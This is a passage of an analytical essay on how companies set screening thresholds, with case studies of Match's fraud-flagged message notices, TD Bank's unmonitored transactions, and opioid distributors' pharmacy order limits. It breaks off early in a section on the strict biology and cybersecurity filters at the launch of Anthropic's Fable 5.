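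Match also screened senders for fraud. *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2019), filed by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), alleges that between 2013 and mid-2018 Match held back flagged users' messages to subscribers until it had finished its fraud review. It allegedly delivered their messages to non-subscribers immediately, with the usual invitation.

Recipients who subscribed before the review ended could read the suspected fraudster's message, while those who subscribed after Match had deleted the account found the profile "unavailable". When customers complained, Match replied that the other member might have temporarily hidden their profile.

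The FTC gave these figures for June 2016 to May 2018:

| Measure | Figure |
| --- | --- |
| Accounts with withheld messages that Match later confirmed as fraudulent | 87.8% |
| Messages delivered to non-subscribers that Match would have withheld from subscribers | About 4 million |
| People who received them | About 2.25 million |
| Recipients who subscribed within 24 hours | More than 250,000 |
| All subscriptions bought within 24 hours of a notice about a fraudulent contact | 499,691 |

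The last figure is larger apparently because it also covers other kinds of contact, such as "likes".

The flag was correct about seven times in eight. Since the other senders may have been honest, it was reasonable to hold messages for review instead of deleting them. But whether a recipient pays doesn't affect how likely the sender is to be a fraudster, so the flag's accuracy can't explain why Match treated paying and non-paying recipients differently.

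Revenue more easily explains the difference in treatment. Match could lose a customer if a scam message reached a subscriber, but could gain one by notifying a non-subscriber of such a message. 250,000 three-month subscriptions at $23.99 a month, the price shown in the complaint, would bring in about $18 million before discounts.

Not all of that money came from the notices, because some people would have subscribed that day anyway. To estimate the notices' effect, we would need to compare recipients with similar non-subscribers who received none. But Match tracked how many people subscribed soon after these notices, so it knew that many sales followed messages from fraudsters.

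### Match's defence

In its reply to the lawsuit, Match (2019) said "fraud is never good for business" and accused the FTC of misrepresenting internal emails and relying on cherry-picked data. It said the vast majority of the accounts the FTC called fraudulent belonged to spammers, bots and people with something to sell, rather than romance scammers. It also said that no more than 1% of emails on the site had been fraudulent since 2013, and that it caught 85% of improper accounts within four hours and 96% within a day.

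The distinction between spam and romance scams affects how much money victims could lose, but it matters less for the notices, because neither bots nor scammers are romantically interested in the recipient. The 1% figure is also compatible with the FTC's numbers, since 4 million messages would be 1% of 400 million. The figure covers all emails on the site, whereas the complaint concerns those Match had already flagged.

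Match's speed in handling improper accounts weakens its defence. If it could deal with nearly all of them within a day, it could have held the notices until the review was over, as it did with messages to subscribers. Honest senders would presumably have had to wait a day or so for a reply.

Non-subscribers couldn't read the messages, so they were arguably in no danger while the review continued. That would justify leaving a message unread in their inbox, but not sending them an advertisement for it.

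### Why no court judged the practice

In March 2022, Judge Ed Kinkeade dismissed the FTC's two counts about fraudulent messages, and the agency could not bring them again. He based the dismissal on Section 230, the law that protects online services from most claims over what their users post. *Quick Links from the Past Year, Part 7 (Section 230)* (Goldman, 2022) calls the dismissal "a rare and surprisingly bad loss" for the FTC.

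In one count, the FTC accused Match of misleading people with the notices. Kinkeade held that the harmful material was the user's message, not the advertisement, and that automatic notifications are neutral tools. He noted that any message could trigger a notice, and that the FTC hadn't accused Match of deliberately advertising only fraudulent messages. But Match wrote the words "he's expressed interest in you" and sent them after its own software had flagged the sender. Advertising Law Updates' *Court Says Section 230 Immunity Bars Certain FTC False Advertising Claims* says the ruling may protect some content that marketers create themselves, if it is based on what others provide.

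The other count accused Match of exposing new subscribers to fraud. Kinkeade treated this as a complaint about how Match screened its users, which is a publisher's job. He also relied on a part of Section 230 that protects good-faith efforts to block objectionable material, and applied it to Match's different fraud reviews for subscribers and non-subscribers. If other courts accept this reasoning, a company could give its less valuable users weaker protection and use the same provision as a defence.

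The same ruling kept the FTC from recovering any of the $844 million it sought, according to *Match Group Avoid $844 Million Fine For Defrauding Customers* (Global Dating Insights). In August 2022, Kinkeade dismissed the two counts again, this time against a Match subsidiary (*Judge Again Dismisses 2 FTC Claims Against Match*, Mealey's, 2022).

The FTC settled what remained of the case in August 2025. Under the FTC's *Proposed Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025), Match paid $14 million without admitting or denying the allegations. It also agreed to explain the conditions of its six-month guarantee, make cancellation simple, and stop locking out customers who disputed a charge. The order does not mention messages from flagged accounts, and the FTC omitted them from its description of the original complaint when it announced the settlement.

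The FTC had proposed $60 million in 2018, before it sued, according to Match Group's *Match Responds to FTC lawsuit* (2019). The payment was much smaller than that, and also less than the roughly $18 million above, although that figure covers different conduct.

According to the FTC, Match stopped treating the two groups differently in mid-2018, more than a year after the investigation began. The fact that the settlement doesn't mention the practice therefore doesn't mean that it continues. But no trial tested the FTC's figures or Match's explanation of them.

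### Data that would separate the two kinds of exemption

The most useful figure would be how often careful review overturns the original flag for each type of account. Suppose reviewers overturn 60% of flags on news outlets, 10% of flags on large advertisers, and 10% in a random sample of ordinary users' flagged posts that get the same review. The exemption for news outlets would then correct a real weakness in the software, but large advertisers would be getting special treatment even though flags on their posts are as reliable as those on ordinary users' posts. The reviewers shouldn't know which list an account is on, because they might overturn more flags on important customers.

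The Board asked Meta to publish overturn rates by category. Meta said it would work out what it could share in an annual report, but didn't commit to specific figures. It also refused to let past overturn rates affect what happens to a post during review, because this might create a presumption of guilt. But users on a cross-check list already get the benefit of the doubt, which ordinary users don't.

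Overturn rates measure only how often an exemption prevents a mistake. We would also need to know how much harm the delay causes. The Board suggested measuring this by counting the views of posts that stayed up during the extra review and were then found to break the rules, but Meta refused to publish the count.

The $1,500 cut-off for advertisers creates a natural experiment, because companies that spend $1,450 a day should be very similar to those that spend $1,550, apart from the exemption. If the companies above the cut-off suffer far fewer wrongful blocks and run hardly any more scams, the exemption works well and Meta should consider extending it to smaller advertisers. That would be true even if Meta introduced it to protect revenue. If the main difference is that more rule-breaking ads stay up, the exemption is hard to justify.

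How a company responds to repeated violations also helps show why it exempts an account. If the exemption is meant to prevent mistakes, it should end when reviewers keep finding that the flags were correct.

The best evidence in Match's case would be a test of how sales changed when the company held back notices until its fraud review was complete. If managers had seen subscriptions fall in such a test and kept sending the notices for that reason, there would be little doubt that the exemption was meant to protect sales.

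## TD Bank: leaving most transactions unmonitored

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the US, never checked most of its customers' transactions, so its thresholds had little effect on them. In October 2024 the bank, a subsidiary of Canada's Toronto-Dominion, pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to maintain an inadequate anti-money-laundering programme.

In the Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, TD admitted that its software did not monitor 92% of transactions, worth about $18.3 trillion, between January 2018 and April 2024. Three laundering networks moved over $670 million through its accounts. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) adds many details from inside the bank. TD neither admits nor denies allegations beyond its plea, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2024).

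### How banks monitor transactions

US law requires banks to look for signs of money laundering and report them. At a large bank, software checks transactions against rules called scenarios. A scenario might flag personal accounts that receive at least $10,000 in transfers within five days. When an account matches, the software raises an alert, and an analyst decides whether the activity is suspicious. If it is, the bank generally has 30 days to send a report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury.

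An alert doesn't normally stop the payment, and closing the account is a separate decision. Honest customers rarely learn that they triggered an alert. A false alarm therefore mainly takes up an analyst's time.

The dollar amounts in the scenarios act as thresholds, and a bank can test them by reviewing transactions just below each one. If many of those look suspicious, the threshold is too high. In 2018, after another bank had settled with prosecutors partly for abandoning this method, an executive who later ran TD's US programme described it to colleagues. TD had effectively stopped using it too, and tested only one of its roughly 40 scenarios from 2018 to 2022.

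### What TD left out

Even regular tests of this kind would not have revealed TD's biggest gap, which was in coverage. From about 2011, the bank didn't monitor domestic ACH transfers (electronic payments that Americans use for wages and bills), most cheques, or transfers between its own accounts.

TD did not monitor 92% of its transactions, which made up 74% of total value. This implies that the average unmonitored transaction was about $1,250 and the average monitored one about $5,000. So TD examined a larger share of large payments than of small ones, and many of the payments it did not monitor were low-risk. But if laundered money had made up the same share of monitored and unmonitored dollars, even perfect monitoring scenarios would have caught only 26% of it.

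Launderers can also choose the bank that obstructs them least. Da Ying Sze, who moved about $474 million through TD with his associates, tried many banks and said TD had by far the most permissive policies. Another network made about 70% of its withdrawals in Colombia from TD accounts.

TD's scenarios also had gaps. TD admitted that it added none from at least 2014 until late 2022 and removed at least nine. FinCEN found that TD introduced a dozen between 2013 and 2015, so the bank may have stopped adding them slightly later than 2014. In 2011, TD switched off its scenarios for large cash deposits by businesses, intending to recalibrate them, and left them off for over a decade. One of them would have raised about 161 alerts on a supposed jewellery business that deposited $122 million in cash, and another 271 on accounts that Sze's network controlled.

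Adding a product to TD's monitoring system didn't always help. TD began offering Zelle, a person-to-person payment service, in 2017, and in 2020 it added Zelle payments to two scenarios designed for bank wires. The scenarios flagged customers who received at least $10,000 or sent at least $9,000 within five days, but TD limited personal Zelle transfers to $10,000 in 30 days. The bank expected fewer than ten alerts a month. When its regulator asked about Zelle monitoring in 2021, TD gave the accurate but uninformative reply that it had "scenario based monitoring" of the service.

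TD also stopped updating the list of high-risk countries that its scenarios used. Managers approved only changes that would not increase false positives, so staff could remove countries but not add them. One review of cash machine withdrawals found that including every high-risk country would increase monthly alerts by more than 250%.

### Who warned the bank

Employees, auditors, consultants and regulators all pointed out weaknesses:

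| Year | Warning or proposal | What TD did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 | Staff proposed monitoring domestic ACH transfers | An executive rejected the proposal |
| 2013 | Regulators fined TD $37.5 million over a Ponzi scheme and told it to plan for new risks | In 2020, its auditors found that it still had no procedure for adding scenarios |
| 2015 | Its regulator told it to monitor high-risk customers more closely | Managers shelved the project, partly over cost, but told the regulator for three years that it was under way |
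| 2019 | Analysts found 74 accounts funnelling money to Colombia | Managers dropped proposed changes to branch rules |
| 2019–20 | An employee raised the lack of ACH and cheque monitoring | Supervisors didn't adopt the proposed fix |
| 2020 | Staff requested a scenario for Zelle | TD introduced it in 2023 |
| 2023 | Tests of a new system showed how much the old one missed | Executives saw at least four presentations but didn't tell regulators |

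Senior executives set the tight budgets, but it is less clear how much they knew about the unmonitored transactions. The boards received audit findings and heard that staffing was inadequate. However, FinCEN found no evidence that the officer in charge of the US programme told the boards about the unmonitored cheques. That officer also had staff remove recommendations about the Colombian accounts from a briefing for senior managers, including one to "dig deeper for more individuals".

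Branch staff could see some of the laundering. Sze sometimes brought in more than $1 million in cash in a day, and he gave employees more than $57,000 in gift cards. When one employee asked how this was not money laundering, a colleague replied, "oh it 100% is". Some branches reported Sze's network internally, but the team handling these reports was understaffed. In August 2020, a manager let the team tell branches to stop sending repeat reports on the same customers unless the activity changed or lasted beyond 60 days. Several employees took this to mean that the bank accepted the risk.

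Even after TD decided to drop a customer, it took nearly four months on average to close the account between 2018 and 2021. For much of that period, one person handled thousands of closure requests a year. Customers whose accounts were waiting to be closed moved another $5.16 billion.

### Revenue, cost or neglect?

Attorney General Merrick Garland said that TD "chose profits over compliance with the law", as quoted in the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024). The bank may have wanted to keep suspicious customers' business or to avoid paying for checks on them, and there is much stronger evidence for the second motive.

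TD expected every department to keep its budget the same from year to year, a policy it called the "flat cost paradigm". It spent less on anti-money-laundering work in the US in 2021 than in 2018, while its US bank's profits rose by about 26%. In their self-assessments, the two executives responsible for this work cited their ability to work within the flat budget. When staff asked for new monitoring scenarios in 2021, managers answered that these were "regrettable spend" unless absolutely required.

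A flat budget makes a growing bank more lenient even if nobody changes a threshold. Suppose a team has just enough analysts to review every alert, and the number of alerts grows by 10% a year. After seven years the team can review only about half. The bank must then hire people, let alerts pile up or generate fewer. In 2018 TD had a backlog of more than 70,000 alerts. When a senior executive expressed concern the following year, the head of the global programme responded partly by looking for ways to "scale back review or investigative rigor".

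Revenue, or at least the wish to please customers, influenced some decisions. TD considered changes to branch rules that might have stopped the Colombian withdrawals, but abandoned them because they would affect the "customer experience" and require extra staff. Those withdrawals rose from $28.6 million in 2018 to $151.8 million in 2021. Sales staff also wrote that cash made their relationship with the supposed jewellery businesses "so lucrative", and the bank waived some of those customers' fees.

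But neither the Department of Justice nor FinCEN says the bank left ACH transfers and cheques unmonitored because it feared losing customers. Monitoring them in the background would have bothered few people.

Some of what happened was neglect. The officer in charge was the only person who received regular reports that singled out companies in Sze's network, but she didn't read them carefully because she assumed other executives were getting them too. A software upgrade due in October 2017 took until December 2019, and TD froze its scenarios in the meantime. It then decided to replace the system and froze them again. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2024), which supervises national banks, concluded that TD had acted "recklessly".

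But managers repeatedly considered improvements and rejected them because of cost, so neglect can't explain everything. Cost control was probably the main cause of the gaps in monitoring, and neglect made them worse. TD is therefore weaker evidence than Meta that companies protect the income they get from harmful customers. Still, it shows that a company can become very lenient even when it earns little from the people it fails to catch.

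### Penalties and reforms

Four authorities penalised TD, and some gave it credit for what it paid the others:

| Authority | Penalty announced | Paid after credits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Department of Justice | $1,887 million | $1,763 million |
| FinCEN | $1,300 million | $757 million |
| OCC | $450 million | $450 million |
| Federal Reserve | $123.5 million | $123.5 million |
| Total | $3,760 million | $3,094 million |

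The criminal fine depended on how long the failure lasted. According to Latham & Watkins' *Landmark Bank Secrecy Act Resolution Signals Increasing Focus* (2024), prosecutors used a rule that allows a fine of up to $500,000 a day. At the maximum rate, the fine for January 2014 to October 2023 would be about $1.8 billion, and TD's 20% reduction for partial cooperation brings that close to the actual fine of $1.43 billion. A daily fine gives a bank a reason to fix its system early, even if nobody has yet caught a launderer using it.

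TD may not have lost money overall. Saving about $310 million a year for ten years would have covered the penalties. FinCEN didn't publish the amount saved, but found that TD had spent "an order of magnitude less" than its peers. BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. remediation efforts remain a priority for TD Bank* (2026) reports that repairing the US programme cost $561 million this year and should cost $350–400 million next year. Repairing a programme costs more than maintaining one, but these figures suggest that the savings could have been similar in size to the penalties.

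The limits on growth may therefore be a stronger deterrent. The OCC capped the US bank's assets at their level on 30 September 2024. If TD misses its deadlines for reform, the regulator can make the bank cut its assets by up to 7%, and by up to another 7% for each further year it remains late. TD also needs the regulator's consent to open branches, and its board must justify the resources it devotes to compliance before paying dividends. The Federal Reserve ordered TD to move the staff responsible for US compliance to the US, according to BankersOnline.

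More than two years later, TD is still working on its planned fixes, which it expects to complete in 2027. It also wants to open 100 US branches by the end of 2028, if regulators agree. Its US profits have grown quickly despite the cap, as *For TD Bank, US is source of both profits and headaches* (Place, 2026) reported in August.

Some former TD Bank employees have also been prosecuted, though for helping launderers rather than for setting the budget. Two mid-level employees received prison sentences in July for helping to move nearly half a billion dollars (Ni, 2026, *Ex-TD Bank employees sentenced in money-laundering scheme*). In October, *Former Florida TD Bank employee admits laundering millions for Colombian criminals* (Appel, 2026) reported a guilty plea over another $4.8 million.

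An independent consultant is now searching TD's transactions since 2018 for suspicious activity that the bank failed to report. The results, due by April 2027, should give a much better idea of how much harm the lack of monitoring did. The $670 million in the plea is less than 0.004% of the $18.3 trillion that went unmonitored, but it includes only the networks that investigators happened to find.

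### Closing lawful customers' accounts

Banks can also be too strict. Suppose a small business earns a bank 100, wrongly closing its account costs the bank a further 50, and keeping a launderer costs it 10,000 in expected penalties. Under the threshold formula, the bank should close any account with more than a 1.5% chance of belonging to a launderer, so it would drop a customer who was 98% likely to be honest. That customer might be unable to pay staff or suppliers for weeks, but little of this harm falls on the bank. The customer also has trouble contesting the decision, because US banks are not allowed to reveal that they have filed a suspicious activity report.

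There is some evidence that banks behave this way. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, published a survey of banks near the Mexican border. The office estimated that about 80% of these banks had closed accounts because of money-laundering risk. A similar share had limited or refused accounts for high-risk customers because they attracted heavier oversight. The survey doesn't show how many of these customers were honest, so we can't use it to work out how many closures were mistakes.

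In its order against TD, FinCEN encourages banks to consider reducing risk by monitoring an account more closely or limiting certain services instead of closing it. Sometimes the authorities want a suspicious account to stay open. Latham & Watkins notes that TD refused a government request to keep open certain accounts connected to the laundering networks.

US policy has recently turned against account closures, but mainly those made for other reasons. In August 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against "politicized or unlawful debanking". He directed regulators to remove "reputation risk" from their guidance and to look for banks that had turned customers away over their politics, religion or lawful business. In December, the OCC reported that the nine largest national banks had restricted services to some lawful industries, such as firearms and oil, between 2020 and 2023.

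These measures do much less for a shopkeeper whose cash deposits look suspicious, because banks still face large fines for missing real laundering. In October 2026, FinCEN fined Bank of America $1.2 billion, $750 million of which it credited to the OCC, according to MLex's *Bank of America fined $1.2bn for anti-money laundering, sanctions failures*. The bank admitted violations from 2018 to 2025 in FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026). The same month, regulators fined American Express $350 million over alleged failures to detect and report $13 billion in potentially illicit activity, according to Law360's *Amex Fined $350M Over Anti-Money Laundering Lapses*. A bank that is unsure about a small cash business probably still risks more by keeping the account than by closing it.

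## Opioid distributors: raising a pharmacy's order limit

TD Bank's thresholds had little effect because its software skipped most transactions. Drug distributors could check every order they received, but they could also raise the limit for any pharmacy that kept reaching it.

Distributors buy medicines from manufacturers and sell them to pharmacies. Three companies, McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen (now Cencora), control about 85% of the US supply. Between 2005 and 2016, they sent more than 900 million doses of the opioid painkillers hydrocodone and oxycodone to West Virginia, about 500 per resident. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Red Flags and Warning Signs Ignored* (2018) uses the companies' records to examine how this happened.

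### The duty to report suspicious orders

US regulations require distributors to run a system that detects suspicious orders and to report each one to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) when they discover it. An order is suspicious if it is unusually large or frequent, or departs substantially from a normal pattern. Distributors must also investigate their customers and guard against diversion, the movement of drugs from medical use into illegal sale.

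The regulations don't set a maximum number of pills, so many distributors chose a monthly limit for each pharmacy and type of drug. This limit is a threshold, and the quantity ordered is a crude risk score.

H.D. Smith, a smaller distributor, grouped pharmacies by their total sales, calculated each group's average purchases of a drug, and set the limit at three times that average. If the average was 10,000 doses a month, a pharmacy could buy 30,000 before the system held an order. The limit can catch a pharmacy that buys far more than its peers, but if prescribing doubles everywhere, the limit eventually doubles too.

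### McKesson's limit and the Sav-Rite pharmacy

McKesson adopted limits under pressure from the DEA. In January 2006, DEA officials confronted the company about more than two million doses of hydrocodone that it had shipped to six suspected internet pharmacies in 12 days. That August, the agency moved to revoke the registration of McKesson's distribution centre in Lakeland, Florida. After negotiations, McKesson introduced a limit in May 2007 that allowed every pharmacy the same 8,000 doses a month of each of four commonly abused drugs, including hydrocodone and oxycodone.

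If a pharmacy exceeded its order limit, McKesson's staff were supposed to examine its past purchases. If doubts remained, they had to visit the pharmacy and then refer the case to a vice president. But the policy didn't tell them to block the order in the meantime. McKesson began blocking such orders only in 2008.

In 2007, McKesson sent an average of 9,650 hydrocodone pills a day to the Sav-Rite pharmacy in Kermit, West Virginia, a town of 406 people. That was more than the pharmacy's limit for a whole month. At that rate, Sav-Rite received 289,500 pills in 30 days, 36 times the limit.

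McKesson's staff noticed. In emails on 9 May 2007, they marked the pharmacy for prompt follow-up. On 12 June, the company's lawyer told the DEA that McKesson had completed the first level of review for all customers except chain pharmacies and veterans' hospitals. Yet it supplied Sav-Rite until a site visit on 14 November. At the average rate, it shipped about 1.8 million pills between the emails and the visit. (The Committee's estimate is 2.02 million, apparently because it counted seven full months.)

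McKesson's file on Sav-Rite contained a single document, in which the owner declared that the pharmacy filled only legitimate prescriptions. John Hammergren, McKesson's chief executive, told Congress in 2018 that the company should have dropped Sav-Rite sooner and that its systems weren't automated enough to flag it quickly. Poor automation can't fully explain the delay, because employees had already flagged the pharmacy. McKesson gave the Committee no documents showing what it did about Sav-Rite over the next six months, so we can't tell whether the size of the account contributed to the delay.

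### How a pharmacy got its limit raised

The best evidence of commercial pressure on a limit comes from Cardinal Health. Family Discount Pharmacy in Mount Gay-Shamrock, a town of 1,779 people, was Cardinal's largest buyer of hydrocodone and oxycodone in West Virginia. Its hydrocodone limit changed repeatedly:

| Date | Monthly limit | What Cardinal's records show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 31 October 2008 | Cut from 90,000 to 35,000 | No reason given |
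| November–December 2008 | Raised to 85,000 | Four increases in five weeks |
| 29 December 2008 | Raised to 110,000 | Pharmacy said a competitor had closed; Cardinal noted "data supports quantity" |
| January 2010 | Raised to 150,005 | Pharmacy cited poor service at a nearby Kroger |
| June 2012 | Cut from 154,500 to 100,005 | Decision by a new review committee |
| July 2012 | Cut to 75,005 | Same committee matched the limit to the pharmacy's size |

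The limit peaked at 154,500 doses a month, about 87 for every resident of the town, although some customers probably came from elsewhere. The House Energy and Commerce Committee found no sign that Cardinal had checked whether the competitor had closed.

Under Cardinal's policies at the time, its sales team helped evaluate pharmacies that had reached a limit. In 2009, a sales manager told the compliance team that Family Discount's owner "has become frustrated" with the repeated checks. In April 2010, another employee wrote that "we were at risk of losing Family Discount as a customer" because the system had interrupted deliveries the previous December. The comment shows that Cardinal's staff saw the limit as a threat to sales. But the employee wrote it after the January increase, so it doesn't prove that fear of losing the account caused the increase.

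Cardinal created the review committee around the time it settled allegations by the DEA in 2012. It also agreed to require two people to approve limit increases for its larger customers. That year it reported ten suspicious orders from Family Discount, all after the July cut. A high limit can therefore keep a pharmacy's orders from looking suspicious. In 2008, Cardinal had also raised the limit for another pharmacy, Hurley Drug Company, fifteenfold within two weeks, to 155,000 doses. Hurley never reached that limit in the nearly three years it was in force.

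McKesson also set high limits for particular customers. In 2010 it took back Family Discount, a pharmacy it had apparently dropped earlier for "compliance reasons". On its form for new customers, McKesson asked pharmacies to explain if they expected to buy more than a certain amount of hydrocodone. It set Family Discount's limit at 31 times that amount.

A lower limit could greatly reduce a pharmacy's purchases. While H.D. Smith had no limits, its monthly sales of hydrocodone to Tug Valley Pharmacy, in the town of Williamson, rose from 19,100 doses in July 2007 to 224,400 in November. From spring 2008, it allowed the pharmacy fewer than 50,000 a month. Even if Tug Valley then bought all it was allowed, its purchases were more than three quarters below the November level. H.D. Smith still shipped the pharmacy about 1.24 million doses in 2008, but most of them must have gone out before the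 limit took effect.

### Blocked orders that McKesson didn't report

An order limit can stop a sale without the DEA learning of it. From May 2008 to July 2013, McKesson blocked 1,934 orders for hydrocodone and oxycodone from West Virginia pharmacies but reported none of them to the DEA as suspicious. In Colorado, it processed more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs over about five years and reported 16, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *McKesson Agrees to Pay Record $150 Million Settlement*.

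McKesson told the House Committee that local DEA offices had asked it to stop sending its long lists of large orders because the lists were overloading their fax machines. It understood that the agency wanted the names of problem pharmacies instead, so from 2008 it reported only customers it had stopped supplying. According to McKesson, the DEA saw this plan and didn't appear to object, but the Committee couldn't confirm that.

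The fax problem is a good reason to send shorter reports, but not to leave out orders that McKesson itself had blocked. In December 2007, the DEA wrote to all distributors that they must report suspicious orders "when discovered", and underlined those words. In May 2008, McKesson paid $13.25 million to settle allegations that it hadn't reported such orders, and agreed to report them in future.

McKesson began reporting suspicious orders from West Virginia in August 2013, a few months after the DEA served a warrant on its Colorado distribution centre. It sent more than 10,000 reports by the end of 2017. Yet its shipments of the two opioids to the state rose from 26 million doses in 2012 to 41 million in 2015. Some of the increase may have come from new customers.

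### The distributors' defence

Distributors argue that they don't control demand. The DEA sets annual quotas for how much of each opioid manufacturers can produce, doctors write the prescriptions, and pharmacies order what they need to fill them. But a distributor can't tell from a national quota whether a village pharmacy needs 9,650 pills a day.

The argument about doctors is stronger. FindLaw's *Drug Distributors Win Groundbreaking Opioid Lawsuit in West Virginia* quotes McKesson's lawyers as saying that liability would "force distributors to second-guess doctors' prescribing decisions". A wholesaler has no medical records, so it is badly placed to judge whether a patient needs a drug.

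A distributor can find out which doctors wrote the prescriptions a pharmacy fills. In early 2008, H.D. Smith asked Tug Valley for its prescribing data and found that two doctors had written 87% of its hydrocodone prescriptions. One of them later went to prison for conspiring to misuse a DEA registration. Cardinal told the House Energy and Commerce Committee that it didn't request information identifying prescribers and patients because privacy law protects that information. H.D. Smith's request suggests that a distributor could at least get the doctors' names.

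Distributors also complain, with some justification, that the DEA gave them little guidance. The agency won't endorse any particular monitoring system, its local offices have interpreted the rules differently, and it doesn't tell distributors which of their customers it suspects. All distributors had to report their sales to the DEA, so it knew more than any one of them, but before 2010 it mainly used these data to build cases against suspects it had already identified.

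Unclear guidance is a poor excuse for McKesson's handling of Sav-Rite, whose volume was 36 times a limit that McKesson itself had chosen. It could excuse a distributor for misjudging a pharmacy at twice the normal volume.

### Two rulings for the distributors, with an appeal in between

The city of Huntington and surrounding Cabell County sued the three big distributors in 2017. They sought $2.5 billion to repair the harm from what they argued was a public nuisance, meaning wrongful conduct that damages a whole community. After a ten-week trial without a jury, Judge David Faber ruled for the distributors in July 2022. JURIST's *US federal judge rules drug distributors not responsible* (2022) reports that he saw "nothing unreasonable" in shipping drugs to fill legally written prescriptions.

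In October 2025, three appeals judges unanimously overturned that decision. JURIST's *Federal appeals court resurrects West Virginia opioid lawsuit* (2025) reports that they held that West Virginia law allows nuisance claims over excessive opioid distribution, and told Faber to reconsider the case under the correct legal standards. According to the plaintiffs' lawyer, Paul Farrell, the court also agreed with the DEA that distributors must block suspicious orders. Regulatory Oversight (2025), a legal blog, notes that the public nuisance ruling binds only federal courts in that circuit applying West Virginia law.

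Judge Faber ruled for the distributors again in November 2026. *Judge rules against Cabell-Huntington again in lawsuit against Big 3 opioid distributors* (Jenkins, 2026) quotes Faber's conclusion that "overprescribing—and not illegal prescribing" drove the volume of pills. He found that most doctors had acted in good faith under the medical standards of the time, and that the plaintiffs had no competent evidence of illegal prescribing. Distributors saw only bulk orders, not individual prescriptions. The plaintiffs plan to appeal.

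If Faber is right about the doctors, even well-enforced limits would have stopped only a minority of the pills, because most pharmacies were filling prescriptions that the medical profession then considered normal. A limit based on what similar pharmacies buy can't catch overprescribing that raises orders at nearly all of them.

The ruling doesn't settle whether the distributors handled the most extreme pharmacies properly. Kermit and Mount Gay-Shamrock are outside Cabell County, and the case against McKesson over Sav-Rite rests on more than volume, because McKesson had a limit, knew that the pharmacy stood out and kept shipping.

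### Taking the decision away from sales staff

McKesson's 2017 settlement with the federal government was much stricter than its 2008 settlement. The company paid $150 million and accepted responsibility for failing to report suspicious orders at various times since 2009. It also had to suspend sales of controlled drugs from distribution centres in Colorado, Ohio, Michigan and Florida for several years, according to the DEA's *McKesson Agrees To Pay Record $150 Million Settlement*. FDAnews' *McKesson to Pay Record Fine of $150 Million* adds that McKesson had to accept periodic audits and an independent monitor.

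The same settlement took the final say on pharmacies' limits away from McKesson's sales department and required the company to keep records of requests for increases. Compliance staff still work for a company that profits from the sales, and salespeople can still complain to them. But an outside monitor can now read the reasons given for each increase. That access would have been very useful at Cardinal in 2008.

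In 2022, the three big distributors finalized a national settlement worth up to $21 billion over 18 years. It keeps their sales staff out of decisions on order limits and provides for an outside monitor. BNN Bloomberg's *Opioid distributors win case alleging they fueled drug abuse* reports that West Virginia officials had opted out, arguing that the deal didn't provide for local governments still fighting the crisis.

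The national settlement also requires the companies to pool their data, which fixes a problem that no distributor could fix alone. If they don't share data, a pharmacy with a limit of 8,000 doses at each of three distributors can buy 24,000 without alerting any of them. Sav-Rite received more than 13 million doses of the two opioids between 2006 and 2012, and McKesson supplied less than half of them.

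It is hard to measure how much these reforms have reduced diversion, because opioid prescribing was already falling before 2022.

### When limits keep medicine from patients

A monthly limit applies to the whole pharmacy, so it can block pills for a patient with cancer as well as for someone who plans to resell them. Suppose a pharmacy has a limit of 8,000 doses and 100 regular patients who each need 80 a month. If ten more patients transfer from a nearby pharmacy that has closed, the limit will be too low to serve everyone, even if every prescription is legitimate. Under the system McKesson introduced in 2008, a pharmacy that went over its limit couldn't order any more of that type of drug until the next month.

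The DEA told government auditors in 2015 that "arbitrary thresholds" harm legitimate patients and are no substitute for investigating customers. Since the national settlement, pharmacists have complained that distributors cancelled orders for controlled drugs that patients needed, including buprenorphine, which treats opioid addiction. Order limits can therefore worsen addiction, because patients who can't get buprenorphine may go back to street opioids.

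Under the threshold formula, heavier penalties for a miss justify a stricter limit, but the distributor bears little of the harm when a patient goes without medicine. It loses a small sale and may annoy the pharmacy. Family Discount's explanation that a competitor had closed was what an honest pharmacy in that position would say, and Cardinal could have checked it with a phone call. Quick checks like this would let distributors raise limits for pharmacies that really have gained patients, without taking every pharmacy's word.

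## Anthropic's Fable 5: blocking paying users on purpose, then loosening

Meta banned advertisers only when its software estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. By contrast, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, its most capable public AI model, in June 2026, the model's filters blocked many requests the company considered very likely harmless, including almost every question about biology.

The filters annoyed paying customers, and Anthropic loosened several filters within three months. The strict filters also let the company start selling the model sooner, so it's unclear how much revenue it gave up for safety.

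### Why Anthropic blocked almost all biology

Anthropic released one model in two forms on 9 June. Fable 5 was open to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of organisations that defend important software. Both cost $10 per million input tokens (pieces of words) and $50 per million output tokens.

Fable 5's filters are classifiers that check what users ask and what the model writes. At launch they covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers. Another safeguard covered the development of advanced AI.

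Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic widened the filter because of worrying results in its tests of the new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes one exercise in which six biologists each worked with an AI expert to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the other three produced better plans than any of the specialists, though six teams is a tiny sample. Anthropic concluded from all its tests that the model couldn't replace the few experts able to design new biological weapons, but it found this judgement much less clear than for earlier models.

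Anthropic didn't have a filter ready that was precise enough to distinguish a student's question about viruses from a step towards a weapon. The company estimates in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that waiting for one would have delayed the launch by weeks or months. It decided to block nearly all biology in the meantime, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users.

### The safety margin

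Cybersecurity requests range from the innocent, such as help with ordinary code, to the dangerous, such as a request for a complete attack. In between are ambiguous requests, such as help finding security flaws, which both attackers and defenders look for.

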